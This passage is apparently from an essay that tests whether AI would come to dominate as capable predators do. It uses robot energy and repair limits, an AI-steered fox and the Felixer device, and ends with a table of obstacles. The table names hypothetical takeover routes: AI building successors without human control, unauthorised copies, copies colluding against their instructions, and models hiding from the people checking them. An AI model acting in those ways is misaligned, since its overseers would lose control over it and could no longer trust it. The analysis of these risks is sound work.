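The original claim was partly about ecosystems, where the most capable animal should come to control the rest. Suppose someone releases an AI-controlled robot into a wood to test this. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot weighs about 33 kg, roughly as much as a small wolf, and walks for about 90 minutes on a battery that holds 564 watt-hours. To live without people, a machine like this would need:

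- **Energy.** The robot uses about 376 watts while walking. In central Europe, a square metre of solar panel produces about 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day on average, enough for 1.6 hours of walking, and much less in winter. Eight hours a day would take five square metres of panel. If the robot also carried an H100 chip running at full power, it would use almost three times as much energy. It could instead connect by radio to a data centre, but then it would depend on the people who run the network.
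- **Repair.** A fox's cuts heal, and a vixen with a sore leg can often limp until it recovers. A robot with a broken leg needs a spare part and something able to fit it.
- **Reproduction.** The robot could copy its software in minutes, but a new body would take mines, factories and a chip plant.

For robots, *e*, the number of new predators per kill in the earlier population model, would be zero. At the same death rate of 0.2, 100 robots would fall to about 14 in ten years, however well they hunted. They could still kill many animals first, as a fox does in a henhouse.

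An AI that controlled a living fox would avoid some of these problems. Researchers have already steered beetles and cockroaches with electrodes. The fox would eat, heal and breed, but its cubs would be ordinary foxes unless somebody fitted each one with a device. The AI might learn to open a henhouse latch, but it would still have only one fox's teeth and stomach, and no way to make the other animals obey it.

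The machines that already help control wild animals depend on people. In Australia, conservationists use the Felixer, a solar-powered device that detects passing cats and foxes and squirts poisonous gel onto their fur. In a six-week trial in a fenced reserve, 20 of these machines cut the number of cats by about two thirds. People built them, chose the targets and supplied the gel. An AI that commanded the factories and workers needed to make and supply such machines could decide which animals lived in the wood, as people can now.

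The table gives the position for each obstacle in late 2026:

| Obstacle | Evidence from animals | Status for AI | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Each animal has to feed its own brain, often at the expense of growth or offspring | Weaker: customers and investors pay, and all copies share the cost of training | Investors lose faith, or electricity and chips run short |
| Reproduction | Large-brained species tend to breed slowly | Almost gone for copies, but people still decide when to train new models | AI builds its successors without real human control, or unauthorised copies keep running |
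| Coordination | Free-riding discourages animals from attacking a predator together | Different: copies can cooperate closely when their aims match, but may fight when their instructions conflict | Copies reliably work together against their instructions, or reliably fail to |
| Response | Predators and prey adapt to each other | Still holds: defenders use AI and can change the attacking model | Attacks outpace repairs for a long time, or models learn to hide from the people checking them |
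| Threshold | Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies | Mostly gone for written knowledge, but practical skills are harder to acquire | Robots learn skilled factory and repair work, or prove unable to |
| Dependence | Wild animals feed, heal and breed without help | A new obstacle: people supply the power, chips and repairs | Machines can run and rebuild the whole supply chain, or people can no longer refuse to |
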